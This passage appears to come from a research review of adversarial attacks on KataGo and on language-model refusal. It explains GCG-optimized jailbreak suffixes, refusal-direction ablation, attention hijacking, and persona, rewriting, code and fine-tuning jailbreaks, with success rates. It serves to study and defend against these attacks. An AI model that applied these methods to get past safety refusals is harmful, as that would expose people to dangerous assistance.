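Wang and colleagues looked for signs of the error inside the network. They made pairs of positions that differed by one or two stones. The loop was complete in one position and broken in the other, but the best move and the fate of every group were the same in both. Several versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently. Each of the 256 channels in the network's 26th layer holds one value for every point on the board, and two or three of these channels differed across the whole board between the two positions. The same channels changed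 when KataGo's developers trained it on cyclic positions. In a control pair where the loop was broken in both positions, the channels showed nothing unusual.

These comparisons are good evidence that the loop itself causes the misjudgment, but they don't confirm the counting rule, which Wu offered as an oversimplification. The channels may reflect an error that begins earlier, since the networks trained on cyclic positions start to differ sharply from older ones around layer 21.

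### Three defenses

If the problem is a lack of loops in the training data, adding some should help. In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions with loops. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo at 32 visits. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits, again by capturing loops.

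Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defense and two others. One was a nine-round arms race. Each round, KataGo trained against the latest adversary, and then the adversary trained against the improved KataGo. The other was a new program that used a transformer, which lets distant points exchange information directly. KataGo's convolutional network mostly passes information between neighboring points, which might make large loops hard to recognize. With enough search, the new program played at about the level of the best humans.

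They then trained new adversaries against each defended program:

| Defense | New attack | Visits per move by the defended program | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice from chosen positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice from chosen positions, December 2023 | "Gift" (not cyclic) | 512 | 91% |
| Practice from chosen positions, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | Cyclic, last in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
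| Nine-round arms race | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The defenses made attacks harder. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' website, reports that the cyclic attack on the December 2023 network won only 27% of games at 65,536 visits. The win rate of the separately trained attack on the arms-race program fell from 81% to 4% when that program searched 4,096 positions instead of 512. Each defended program in the arms race also learned to beat the adversary it had trained against, and with a modest amount of search it usually beat all the earlier ones too. But its defense did not carry over well to new versions of the attack, even though the differences look slight to people.

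Loops turned up so often partly because most of the adversaries began as copies of ones that already attacked loops. Two began from an early adversary that did not rely on loops. One of these still developed a cyclic attack, while the other developed the "gift" attack, in which KataGo gives up two stones for no good reason. It then needs to take one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the capture.

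Commenting on *Beyond the Board*, a 2024 summary of these experiments, Wu traced both weaknesses to rare cases. Fights around loops vary in many ways, including the size of the loop, the eyes of the group and the state of the stones inside. Practice games cover ordinary fights well but contain few loops, and the network does not generalize well enough from ordinary fights to those around loops. An adversary needs to find only one or two of the resulting gaps. In the gift attack, the network's predictions stayed the same when Wu changed the version of the repetition rule. The version almost never matters, so the network had apparently learned to ignore it, even in the one shape where it decides the game.

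Tseng and colleagues concluded that the convolutional design was not the cause and suggested that learning by self-play might be. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence against both ideas. Ju and colleagues trained two networks on a million human games and had them play the original adversary from positions that already contained a loop. The adversary beat a purely convolutional network in 70.44% of games and a network that mixed convolutional and transformer layers in 23.91%. Networks can therefore misjudge loops without learning from self-play, and the design seems to matter at least somewhat. Loops are also rare in human games, so a shortage of examples would explain the failure under either kind of training. But both networks were much smaller than KataGo's. Ju and colleagues also did not train a new adversary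 against the mixed network, and KataGo's own defenses looked strong until researchers trained new adversaries against them.

Tseng and colleagues appear to have published the latest test of a top Go program against newly trained adversaries. KataGo has continued to improve since then, so the success rate of a new attack today is unknown, but no published defense has withstood newly trained adversaries.

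### Strong in general, wrong about loops

KataGo's strength in ordinary play is hard to explain by shallow pattern matching. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it by two games to one, but only with a two-stone head start. The Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞 (2026) reported in *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* that the head start put Shin 18.5 points ahead at the start of the deciding game, with an estimated 99% chance of winning. KataGo also had only 20 seconds per move. The best human player needed a head start to win by ordinary means, while an expert who knew about loops could give a KataGo-based bot nine stones and still win. Finding a successful attack on a system therefore does not show that its competence is shallow in general.

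The failure still looks like a shortcut. It affects a recognizable kind of position, in which a group of stones forms a loop, and it goes away when someone breaks the loop. It also appears in programs that different groups trained separately. People can easily see the loop, unlike the fine patterns that serve as non-robust features in images. The strongest evidence is that finding the misjudgment did not require a search against the network. A couple of years before the attack, Wu tested ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero on these cyclic groups and found that both had great trouble with them. The adversary added a way to steer real games into such positions.

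Retraining results complicate this diagnosis. Training on counterexamples largely removed the word-overlap shortcut in language models, so if KataGo had a single faulty counting rule, one might expect training on enough loops to remove it too. KataGo's developers used loops in at most a few tenths of a percent of practice games. But in the arms race, 18% of KataGo's training games were against the adversary, and new kinds of loop still beat it. KataGo may have many separate errors about loops rather than one wrong rule. These errors would still be local, since they leave the rest of its play intact.

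A system can therefore be deeply competent and still have a local shortcut, and we can't distinguish the two from an attack's success alone. Against KataGo without search, the passing trick won 99.9% of games and the cyclic attack won all of them, but the passing trick worked in far fewer settings. It won only about 22% of games against an earlier KataGo network, and it stopped working once KataGo searched 32 positions per move. The cyclic attack still worked when KataGo searched ten million, and people could use it to beat programs that the adversary had never played.

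## What an optimized suffix does inside a language model

Anyone can download the weights of many language models, so researchers can follow an attack through the network and look for the step at which refusal fails. They have done this mostly for optimized suffixes. The standard way to find one is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a search method that Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023. An attacker takes a harmful request $x$, leaves its wording alone, and looks for a string $s$ to put after it. The best string is the one that gives the highest probability to an agreeing opening $y$, such as "Sure, here's how":

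$$\max_{s}\ \log p(y\mid x,s)$$

The objective covers only the opening words of the model's reply. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) explain in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* that it builds on the observation that a model often goes on to comply once its reply begins with agreement.

Searching over text is harder than searching over pictures. An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter, but text consists of tokens (words or pieces of words) that can only be replaced whole. The search therefore uses the slope of the objective as a rough guide to which substitutions might help, tries some of them, keeps the best, and repeats. The resulting string is usually unreadable. In *Targeting Alignment*, Noirot Ferrand, Beugin and colleagues (2025) ran the same search against four open models. It succeeded on 94% of one set of harmful requests against Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct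 but on only 22% against Llama-2-7B-Chat, which has a strong bias toward refusal. A trained classifier judged whether each reply was a refusal.

A suffix leaves every word of the request in place, including any alarming word that had made the model refuse. The attack could work by adding something that the model associates with harmless requests, or by preventing the request from having its usual effect on the reply, but it can't work by deleting a cue from the text. Looking inside the model helps distinguish the two possibilities.

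### The refusal direction

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, its activations, which every layer updates. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in the space of these numbers. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction that corresponds to refusing. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and subtracted one average from the other:

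$$\mathbf r=\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{t\in H}\mathbf x(t)-\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{t\in B}\mathbf x(t)$$

Here $H$ is the set of harmful instructions, $B$ is the set of harmless ones, and $\mathbf x(t)$ is the model's activation on instruction $t$ at a given layer and position. The researchers used positions in the chat template, the fixed markers that the software adds after the user's message to open the assistant's turn. Each combination of layer and position gave a candidate, and they kept the one that best turned refusal off and on.

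They found such a direction in all 13 open chat models they tried, which had 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Removing it from the activations made the models stop refusing most of 100 harmful requests and hardly changed their scores on general tests of knowledge and mathematics. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests too. For example, one model refused to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

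A refusal policy can depend on a single direction without being shallow, because a rule of any complexity can end in a single yes-or-no signal. We therefore learn little about the rule from finding the signal. Removing the direction also requires access to the model's internals, whereas a jailbreak has to work through the prompt.

Arditi and colleagues then tested how a suffix affects this signal. They took 128 harmful instructions that the small model Qwen 1.8B Chat normally refused and ran each one alone, with an adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. They measured how closely the activation at the last position before the reply aligned with the refusal direction. Alignment was very high for the instructions alone and remained high with random suffixes. With the adversarial suffix, it dropped to about the level of 128 harmless instructions.

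They traced the drop to attention heads. The eight heads that contributed most to the refusal direction normally attended to the harmful instruction. With the adversarial suffix added, these heads attended to the suffix instead, and their contribution to refusal fell sharply.

In the control condition, random suffixes of the same length did not weaken the refusal signal, so the model's refusal does not depend on the harmful words coming right before the template. It took a search to find text that weakened the signal, as one would expect from adversarial vulnerability.

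The experiment covered only one small model and one suffix. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025), a later statistical study, supports the main finding, since the suffixes that transferred best were mainly those that pushed activations strongly away from the refusal direction. It is harder to establish what that direction represents. Arditi and colleagues named it for what it does, and they caution that it might represent "harm" or "danger" instead. If it represents harm, the suffix made the model misjudge the request, but the model may have judged the request correctly and complied anyway if the direction represents the decision to refuse.

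### How a suffix crowds out the request

Ben-Tov and colleagues studied suffixes on a much larger scale, generating 1,200 of them on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. They combined these with 741 harmful requests to make nearly 900,000 prompts. A classifier graded each reply from 0 to 1, and a grade of at least 0.65 counted as a success. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%, even though each had been optimized for only one.

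In each of these prompts, the request comes first, followed by the suffix, the template markers, and the reply. Information passes from one position to another only through attention, so researchers can block a single route by setting the attention along it to zero in every layer, a technique called attention knockout. Ben-Tov and colleagues applied it to 1,000 successful jailbreaks. Blocking the route from the suffix to the template markers made almost all of the attacks fail, while blocking the route from the suffix to the opening of the reply made them fail only occasionally.

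The cut might have worked only by preventing the model from opening with agreement, so the researchers supplied that opening themselves. For most suffixes, the cut still stopped more than 60% of the attacks, so the suffix does more than produce the opening it was optimized for.

Knockout shows that a route is necessary. To test whether it is also sufficient, Ben-Tov and colleagues used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. They formed 300 pairs of prompts with the same request, one that had succeeded and one that had failed, and copied the attention outputs at the template markers from the successful run into the failed one. Most of the failed prompts then succeeded, even though their suffixes were unchanged. Also copying the outputs at the first few tokens of the reply helped only a little more.

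Ben-Tov and colleagues call this mechanism shallow because it acts through a few positions just before the reply. "Shallow" here describes where the attack acts, not whether the model refuses based on surface cues.

#### Measuring dominance

The researchers also measured how strongly the suffix affects those positions. In each layer, the attention output at the last template marker is a sum of vectors, with one contribution from each token so far. Let $Y_i$ be the contribution of token $i$, added up over all attention heads, and let $Y$ be the total. The dominance score of a group of tokens $T$ is

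$$D_T=\frac{\left\langle \sum_{i\in T}Y_i,\;Y\right\rangle}{\lVert Y\rVert^2}$$

The score is the group's share of the total, counting only the part of its contribution that lies along the direction of the total. The scores of all tokens add to 1. For example, suppose each vector has only two numbers, the suffix contributes (3, 1), and the request contributes (1, −1). The total is (4, 0), so the suffix scores 12/16 = 0.75 and the request scores 4/16 = 0.25.

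Ben-Tov and colleagues used 30 harmful requests to compare optimized suffixes with other text in the same position, including random words, historical facts, formatting instructions, and a handwritten jailbreak that demanded an affirmative reply. The optimized suffixes' average score over the upper half of the layers was more than 1.5 times that of any other kind of text. In some layers they accounted for nearly all of the attention output, and the request contributed almost nothing.

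Suffixes with higher dominance also tended to work on more requests. Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation in layer 20 was 0.55, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The relationship held when the researchers measured dominance only on prompts the model had refused, so it isn't just a by-product of successful attacks.

A correlation of 0.55 leaves much unexplained, but two interventions suggest that dominance helps cause the attacks to succeed. In the first, the search for suffixes also favored attention to the suffix, and the resulting suffixes worked on an average of 20.9% of requests on Gemma 2, up from 11.2%. In the other, Ben-Tov and colleagues found the strongest 1% of the attention links from the user's message to the template markers and weakened them by 90%. On a set of 1,500 attack prompts, the success rate fell from 60% to 9.3% on Gemma 2, 16.3% on Qwen 2.5 and 23.7% on Llama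 3.1, while scores on two general tests fell by about two points at most.

#### What drowning out implies

These results are hard to explain by a missing cue and favor adversarial vulnerability as the reason suffixes work. The request stays in the prompt, and the model usually refuses again once researchers weaken a few unusually strong links. Its refusal rule therefore still works on the same words when information about them reaches the template. Ordinary text rarely produces such dominant links, even in harmless prompts, so training and normal use would probably not reveal the weakness.

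The experiments do not show that the model has learned a good rule. Suppose a model refused only because it had learned to react to the word "bomb." A suffix could suppress that reaction just as easily as it could suppress a sound judgment about explosives. The experiments examine the path from the request to the reply, but not what the model picks up from the request. So they suggest that this attack does not depend on shortcuts, but the same model may still rely on them elsewhere.

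Dominance measures the size of the suffix's contribution but not its content. A suffix could crowd out the request and also add a signal that resembles harmlessness or agreement. Ben-Tov and colleagues leave the content of the contribution and the role of the network's other components to future work.

### Whether the model still registers harm

In a language model, each position can draw only on earlier positions, and the suffix comes after the request. The activations at the request's own tokens are therefore exactly the same with or without the suffix. The suffix can change what later positions draw from those activations, but it cannot erase any information about harm that they contain.

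This argument doesn't settle how much the model has encoded by that point. To study this, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared the last token of the user's instruction with the last token of the template. At each position, they located the cluster of harmful instructions that the model refused and the cluster of harmless instructions that it accepted, then checked which cluster the model's mistakes were closer to.

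At the end of the instruction, the activations grouped by whether the instruction was harmful, even when the model had accepted a harmful instruction or refused a harmless one. At the end of the template, they grouped by whether the model went on to refuse. The activations thus seem to reflect harm at the first position and the model's decision at the second. The difference between the harmful and harmless clusters at the end of the instruction gives a harmfulness direction. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction is only about 0.1, according to Zhao and colleagues' conference slides, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions.

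Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone can't show that the two directions have different meanings. Zhao and colleagues therefore asked models whether a request could cause harm, allowing only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. For a harmless request, such as making a cake, the models normally answered "No." Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly," while adding the refusal direction left it at "No."

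That comparison has a weakness, because "No" is both the correct answer about a cake and a word that a push toward refusal might produce. In a more informative example from the slides, the model was asked whether making a bomb could cause harm. It normally answered "Certainly," but adding the refusal direction changed its answer to "No." If that direction represented harm, adding it should have strengthened "Certainly." The change suggests that the direction promotes negative or refusing words regardless of what the model has detected about the request.

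#### Harm and refusal under different attacks

Zhao and colleagues applied both readings to jailbreaks that used optimized suffixes, persuasion and prompt templates. The refusal reading fell overall, while the harm reading stayed high for some of the attacks. Arditi and colleagues had earlier found that a suffix suppressed the refusal direction, and they cited 2023 work in which suffixes barely altered a model's representation of harmfulness. The results from Zhao and colleagues help to reconcile these findings, since both can be right if a model represents harm and refusal separately.

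In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) used pairs of synthetic stories to derive directions for 1,036 contrasts, such as honesty versus deception. They then added an optimized suffix to prompts and measured the directions in which activations at the last position before the reply moved most. In three models with eight or nine billion parameters, the activations moved toward concepts such as harmful-content generation and secret disclosure.

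If the suffix made the request look innocent, we would not expect a shift toward harmful-content generation. But the direction might represent being about to comply rather than recognizing that the request is harmful, and a related concept could produce the same measurement. Scherbakov and colleagues also tested whether these shifts affect the models' replies by pushing activations the other way. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average harmfulness of Qwen3-8B's replies under attack fell from 0.527 to 0.079, while pushing in random directions reduced it to 0.377. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the score fell from 0.340 to 0.201, compared with 0.332 for random directions. The choice of direction therefore matters, but in Qwen even random pushes weakened the attack considerably, which fits Pfau's prediction that such attacks rely on fragile prompts.

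Other kinds of jailbreak leave different traces. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, compared three of them in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They did not include optimized suffixes, since Arditi and colleagues had already analyzed them. Chua and colleagues also derived a harm direction for the reply itself, by contrasting harmful replies with harmless ones. This table gives their results for successful attacks on the Llama model:

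| Attack | Harm reading before the reply | Refusal reading before the reply | Harm reading during the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona that claims to have no rules (DAN) | High | Low | High |
| Automated rewriting (PAIR) | Low | High | High |
| Request hidden in code (CodeAttack) | Low | Low | Moderate |

Only the persona attack clearly fits the idea that the model detects harm and complies anyway. The rewriting and code attacks kept the model from detecting harm in the prompt, as expected if detection depends on how requests are phrased. The rewriting attack also fits poorly with the simple account of refusal, because the model complied even though the refusal direction was active before the reply.

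Under all three attacks, the harm reading rose again once the model was writing its answer. Chua and colleagues conclude that the model recognizes harmful content as it produces it. This is easier than recognizing a disguised request, because the harmful material is explicit by then. Still, it means that a model that fails to recognize harm in the prompt may still be able to recognize it in other text.

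They also tried to repair the connection by training models to activate the harm and refusal directions together, both in the prompt and in the reply. Averaged over four kinds of jailbreak, attack success fell to between a quarter and a fifth of its original level in both models. This fits the idea that a weak link between recognizing harm and refusing caused many of the failures. But the training also included direct practice at refusing harmful requests, which may explain part of the drop.

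#### Is the harm reading about harm?

All of these results depend on whether the harm reading reflects harm itself. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) tested this on 15 models using Latent Guard, a monitor that Zhao and colleagues built to flag harmful requests from a model's activations.

Their results support the separation between the two positions. They checked whether each model's reading followed its own behavior on prompts that one model refused and another did not. Their statistic is 0 for a reading that all models share and about 0.45 for a model's own probability of opening with a refusal. It was 0.04 at the end of the instruction and 0.23 at the end of the template. The reading at the end of the instruction is therefore a weak predictor of whether a given model will refuse.

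The harm reading separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly when the prompts were of familiar kinds, but it did much worse when their wording was misleading. Mishra and colleagues tested it on 2,248 misleading prompts, such as harmful requests with a respectable justification and harmless ones with a violent-sounding word. A randomly chosen harmful prompt scored above a randomly chosen harmless one only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A simple classifier that used only words and word pairs reached 75%. That classifier had more training examples, but giving Latent Guard the same 2,000 per class raised its figure only to 65%.

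A better-fitted classifier on the same activations reached 81%, about the same as classifiers that used a general-purpose text representation instead of the model's activations. Its one clear advantage was on requests with a persuasive justification, where it did better than a matching text classifier in all 15 models. The activations therefore contain some information about harm that remains even when a request is persuasive, but the simple direction used in most of these studies doesn't capture it.

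This matters for suffixes, although Mishra and colleagues did not test any. A suffix leaves the alarming words in the request, so a harm reading that tracks wording would stay high whether or not the model had learned what makes a request harmful. A high reading may therefore show only that the model still registers harmful-sounding words.

The claim that the model complies anyway also needs care. Zhao and colleagues, like many researchers, identify refusals by looking for stock phrases in the reply. When Mishra and colleagues arranged an audit of 135 replies that this method had counted as answers to harmful prompts, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others gave a partial or sanitized answer or refused without using the stock phrases. In some apparent cases of recognition without refusal, then, the model probably did hold back.

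#### A weak link between recognition and refusal

Even with these reservations, suffixes probably often stop a model from refusing a request that it has registered as harmful. The request's own tokens carry the information that it is harmful, but too little of that information reaches the part of the prompt that starts the reply. Neither of the two main explanations fits this fully. A shortcut would make the model misclassify which requests are harmful, and an ordinary adversarial example also makes a network misclassify its input, but here part of the network seems to have classified the request correctly. Adversarial vulnerability is still the better fit, because only a search finds strings that have this effect.

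This mechanism also differs from the competing objectives that Wei and colleagues described, where information that favors refusing reaches the computation that produces the response but is outweighed. When a suffix has high dominance, much of that information doesn't reach it. A single suffix may both weaken the request's influence and push the model toward complying, because the search rewards agreement.

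Some evidence suggests that the connection also depends on format. Zhao and colleagues began studying the template because models refused harmful instructions much less often when the markers after the instruction were missing. This failure can be found without searching for an adversarial suffix, and it suggests that safety training taught models to form refusals at markers that were always present in the training data. Relying on the markers resembles a shortcut because it fails when the format changes, although the markers aren't a surface cue for harm, since they follow harmless requests too. This reliance also gives an attacker a small target, which may be why a suffix can have such a large effect by taking over a few positions.

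### Imitating refusals with part of a model

Noirot Ferrand and colleagues proposed that safety training builds a classifier into the model, which sorts requests into those to refuse and those to answer. To try to extract it, they kept only a model's first layers and trained a linear classifier on the output of those layers to predict whether the full model would refuse.

The best of these classifiers reached an F1 score above 80% on all four models with as little as 20% of the layers. The F1 score combines the share of the model's refusals that the classifier predicts with the share of its predicted refusals that are right. If the model refused half of the requests, a classifier that always predicted refusal would score about 67%, so a score above 80% is good but far from perfect.

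This could suggest that refusal depends on simple features that a model computes early, but predicting a decision is easier than reproducing the rule behind it. On familiar data, many features correlate with harm, and nearly any of them is enough to predict the decision. In Mishra and colleagues' experiments, the classifier that used only words and word pairs also separated familiar harmful and harmless prompts well, scoring a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one at least 96% of the time, but this did not show that the language models were counting words.

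The small classifiers did worse when Noirot Ferrand and colleagues tested them on datasets they had not been trained on. Some had learned patterns specific to their training dataset, such as whether its prompts were commands or questions. The classifier for Gemma reached an F1 score of 90% with a fifth of the model's layers on familiar data, but needed half of the layers to reach the same score on an unfamiliar dataset.

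Suffixes provided a stricter test, because those that fooled the whole model should also fool a partial classifier that used the same rule. The share of these suffixes that fooled the classifier leveled off only when it included at least half of the model's layers. The share was then above 70% in most settings and above 95% for Llama 2.

Mishra and colleagues' results suggest why half of the layers might be needed. They measured the reading at the end of the template at each layer. In the first 40% of the layers, it had little to do with whether that particular model would refuse. The connection appeared around 40% to 50% of the way through and grew stronger toward the end. A classifier that uses only the first fifth of a model's layers therefore probably predicts refusals from features of the request, before the model's decision has formed. Its accuracy shows that refusals are easy to predict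 on familiar prompts, but the model's actual rule could be much more complicated.

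## Whether optimized suffixes carry meaning and work on other models

An optimized suffix can crowd out the request before it, but that doesn't explain what the suffix contributes instead. It might exploit an accident in one model's weights, or it might contain patterns that mean something to the model, much as fine patterns in an altered picture of a cat can mean "deer" to an image classifier. Trying the suffix on other models helps to distinguish these possibilities. As with images, an attack that works on several separately trained models probably exploits something they all learned from similar data. If it works on only one model, it more likely exploits an accident.

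The transfer of suffixes between models doesn't by itself show whether the models rely on shortcuts. Models that learn from similar refusals could all pick up the same bad cue, or they could all learn the same good rule along with the same fragile patterns.

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple model to show that whether an attack works on other networks also depends on where it acts. Suppose a network turns an input $x$ into a list of numbers $\phi(x)$ and computes its answer as $w\cdot\phi(x)$. A second network can give exactly the same answers using a rotated version of those numbers, if its weights compensate for the rotation. Any change to the input then changes both networks' answers equally. But a change $\delta$ directly to the internal numbers shifts the first network's answer by $w\cdot\delta$ and the second's by $w\cdot Q\delta$,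 where $Q$ is the rotation. If there are 4,096 internal numbers, $Q is random, and $\delta$ is chosen to do the most damage to the first network, the second network's answer shifts on average about 1.2% as much, and is equally likely to shift in either direction.

A suffix made of ordinary tokens changes the input, so it would transfer perfectly between two models that computed the same function. If it works on one model but not another, the two models respond differently to that string, even if they answer normal prompts similarly. Gupta and colleagues optimized text suffixes on pairs of vision-language models, which accept pictures as well as text, and tested them on 14 other such models using text alone. A single suffix could succeed on anywhere from none to all of the requests, depending on the model. Suffixes also seemed to transfer better between models built on the same language model.

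### Unreadable text that several models understand

Some unreadable strings have a meaning that several models can use. In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) searched for garbled versions of ordinary passages from which two small models could still reconstruct the original. They gave the garbled passages to five other models and asked questions about them. One set of passages described things that don't exist, so the models could not answer from memory. The models answered 80% of the questions about this set correctly, compared with 98% for the normal text and 54% for a version with shuffled words and stray symbols. On simple arithmetic problems, the corresponding figures were 54%, 88% and 27%.

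The shuffled version is an important control because the search started from it and many of the original words remained. Those words alone were enough for many of the answers. But the search added something that raised GPT-4o's score on the first set from 61% to 88%, although GPT-4o was not used in the search.

These strings came from a search for text that preserves a meaning, whereas a search for text that makes a model agree need not produce anything meaningful. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Adversarial Suffixes Reveals Non-Robust Shortcuts of Safety Monitors* (2026) gives some evidence that it can, reporting that suffixes against small safety classifiers exploit non-robust features that people can interpret.

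### Suffixes fitted to harmless answers

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Unleashing the Unseen*, applied the features hypothesis to chat models. They had Llama 2 rewrite the answers to 1,000 harmless requests in one of two styles, as poems or as numbered points, and used GPT-4 to filter out anything harmful or of poor quality. They then searched for a single suffix that would make a model give answers like these. They added the suffix to 500 other harmless requests to see whether it produced the style, and to 520 harmful ones to see whether it stopped the model from refusing. People judged the style, and GPT-4 Turbo judged the attacks.

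| Model | Style | Harmless requests answered in that style | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Numbered points | 86.8% | 67.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | Poem | 87.2% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | Numbered points | 88.6% | 88.3% |
| Mistral 7B | Poem | 74.2% | 66.8% |

The search used no harmful answers, yet the numbered-points suffix made Llama 2 comply with two thirds of the harmful requests. So a suffix can break refusal even when it carries a feature that is useful and harmless elsewhere. The poem suffix changed Llama 2's style just as reliably but didn't break refusal, which means that the feature has to interfere with refusal as well as be strong.

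Numbered points may interfere because they are closely tied to compliance. When Zhao and colleagues fitted suffixes to harmful answers instead, one of the successful suffixes also made Llama 2 answer harmless requests in bullet points. They suspect this is because many harmful prompts involve step-by-step instructions. A compliant answer to such a prompt looks like a numbered list, whereas a model can easily refuse in a poem. The suffix may therefore work much like the style rules that Wei and colleagues used, which kept the model from refusing in its usual way. Its success would then be a case of competing objectives rather than evidence about how the model recognizes harm. A useful control would be to ask for numbered points in plain words and measure how often the model complies.

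The results for Mistral 7B are harder to interpret because Zhao and colleagues describe the model as weakly aligned and don't report how often it complied without a suffix. Some of the 66.8% may therefore not be due to the poem suffix. They also fitted a separate suffix to each model, so the experiment did not test transfer between models. The features they studied are easy for people to recognize, unlike the fine patterns in the image experiments. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that models may also have non-robust features that produce no recognizable style.

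A related experiment provides better evidence that the format itself matters. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on 1,000 harmless examples instead of adding a suffix. GPT-4o went from complying with none of the harmful requests to complying with 72.7% after training on numbered points, but only 4.9% after training on poems and 0.5% after training on randomly chosen harmless examples. Training on numbered points also made Llama 2 much less likely to refuse. It complied with 80.4% of the requests, compared with 14.2% after training on poems and 20.2% after training on the random examples.

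### How often suffixes transfer

In 2023, Zou and colleagues introduced the standard suffix search and reported that suffixes optimized on small open models also worked on closed ones, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Many researchers concluded that such suffixes transfer easily. Meade, Patel and Reddy tested this on 13 open models in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025). They repeated the search on the three combinations of models that had worked best in 2023, producing three suffixes for each combination. For every target model, they subtracted the share of harmful requests it answered without a suffix from the share it answered with one.

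The suffixes often worked on some models, such as Koala-7B and MPT-7B-Chat, but their average effect was close to zero on all six models in the Llama 2, Gemma and Starling families. Two other automated attacks gave similar results. Transfer failed even between the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2.

These findings are consistent with the 2023 experiments. Meade and colleagues obtained similar results on most of the open models that both studies covered. They also reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 Turbo but found little transfer to GPT-4. They attribute their different conclusion mainly to testing a wider range of models. Results from closed models are weak evidence either way, because developers may have blocked known suffixes or added filters that outsiders can't see.

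Some failures to transfer are also weak evidence about whether models share a weakness, because the suffixes barely worked on the model they were optimized on. Suffixes optimized on Llama 2 13B raised compliance on that model by an average of only 4 percentage points, and two of the three had no effect after 24 hours of searching.

#### Preference optimization and fine-tuning

The six resistant models also shared a training method, preference optimization, which uses comparisons between answers. The more vulnerable models had learned to refuse by imitating example answers (supervised fine-tuning).

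Meade and colleagues examined this contrast by fine-tuning several models, including an unaligned Llama 2 model that they trained on answers from the official chat version. On five sets of harmful requests without suffixes, this model was almost as safe as the preference-optimized models, and on average it gave fewer harmful answers than one of the Starling models. But after 100 steps of the suffix search, compliance had risen by at least 40 percentage points in this and other fine-tuned models, while it had not risen at all in Llama 2 7B Chat or that Starling model.

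Suffixes that worked on fine-tuned models also generalized to new requests. They were found using only 25 instructions but worked nearly as well on requests for hate speech and on controversial topics. The suffixes therefore did more than disable a reaction to particular words or subjects in those 25 instructions.

In the closest comparison, Meade and colleagues trained two copies of a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the same dataset, one with fine-tuning and the other with preference optimization, and both were about equally vulnerable. This result doesn't support the idea that fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate refusals while preference optimization teaches it the rule behind them. However, they suggest that the model may have been too small, or the data too limited, for preference optimization to work properly. It is also unclear how much of the resistant models' resistance came from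 preference optimization, because several had gone through extensive testing by people trying to break them.

The contrast still matters for judging what a model has learned. Two models can refuse ordinary harmful requests about equally often but differ greatly in how easily a search finds suffixes that get past their refusals. The more vulnerable model may have learned a worse rule, or the same rule may have less influence on its answers, and the attack's success rate doesn't show which is true.

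### What predicts transfer

In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues looked for measurable properties that distinguish suffixes that transfer from those that don't. They optimized 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests on each of four models, then tried each suffix on the other 99 requests, which gave 990,000 suffix-request pairs per model.

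Similarity between requests explained at most about 5% of the variation in whether a suffix transferred successfully, which suggests that suffixes don't work mainly by matching the subject of their original request. The push away from the refusal direction mattered much more. With the other measures held at their averages, a one-standard-deviation increase in this push multiplied the odds of success by about 21 in Qwen 2.5 3B and about 3 in Llama 3.2 1B.

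A push away from refusal is already close to a success, so this finding describes how a suffix succeeds better than it explains why. Ball and colleagues also tested whether the push causes transfer, by making the search favor it. On Llama 3.2, the success rate rose from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best of six settings but fell below the original rate at the two strongest. The push probably contributes to transfer, but increasing it makes only a small difference on a resistant model.

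Suffixes optimized on Llama 3.2 worked on Qwen far more often than suffixes optimized on Qwen worked on Llama 3.2. If transfer depended only on what the two models had learned in common, we would expect it to be about equal in both directions. Transfer also depends on the strength of the suffix and the target's resistance, so a failure to transfer doesn't prove that a suffix exploits something specific to one model's weights. The suffix may exploit a shared pattern too weakly to overcome the target's refusal.

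#### Similar models share weaknesses

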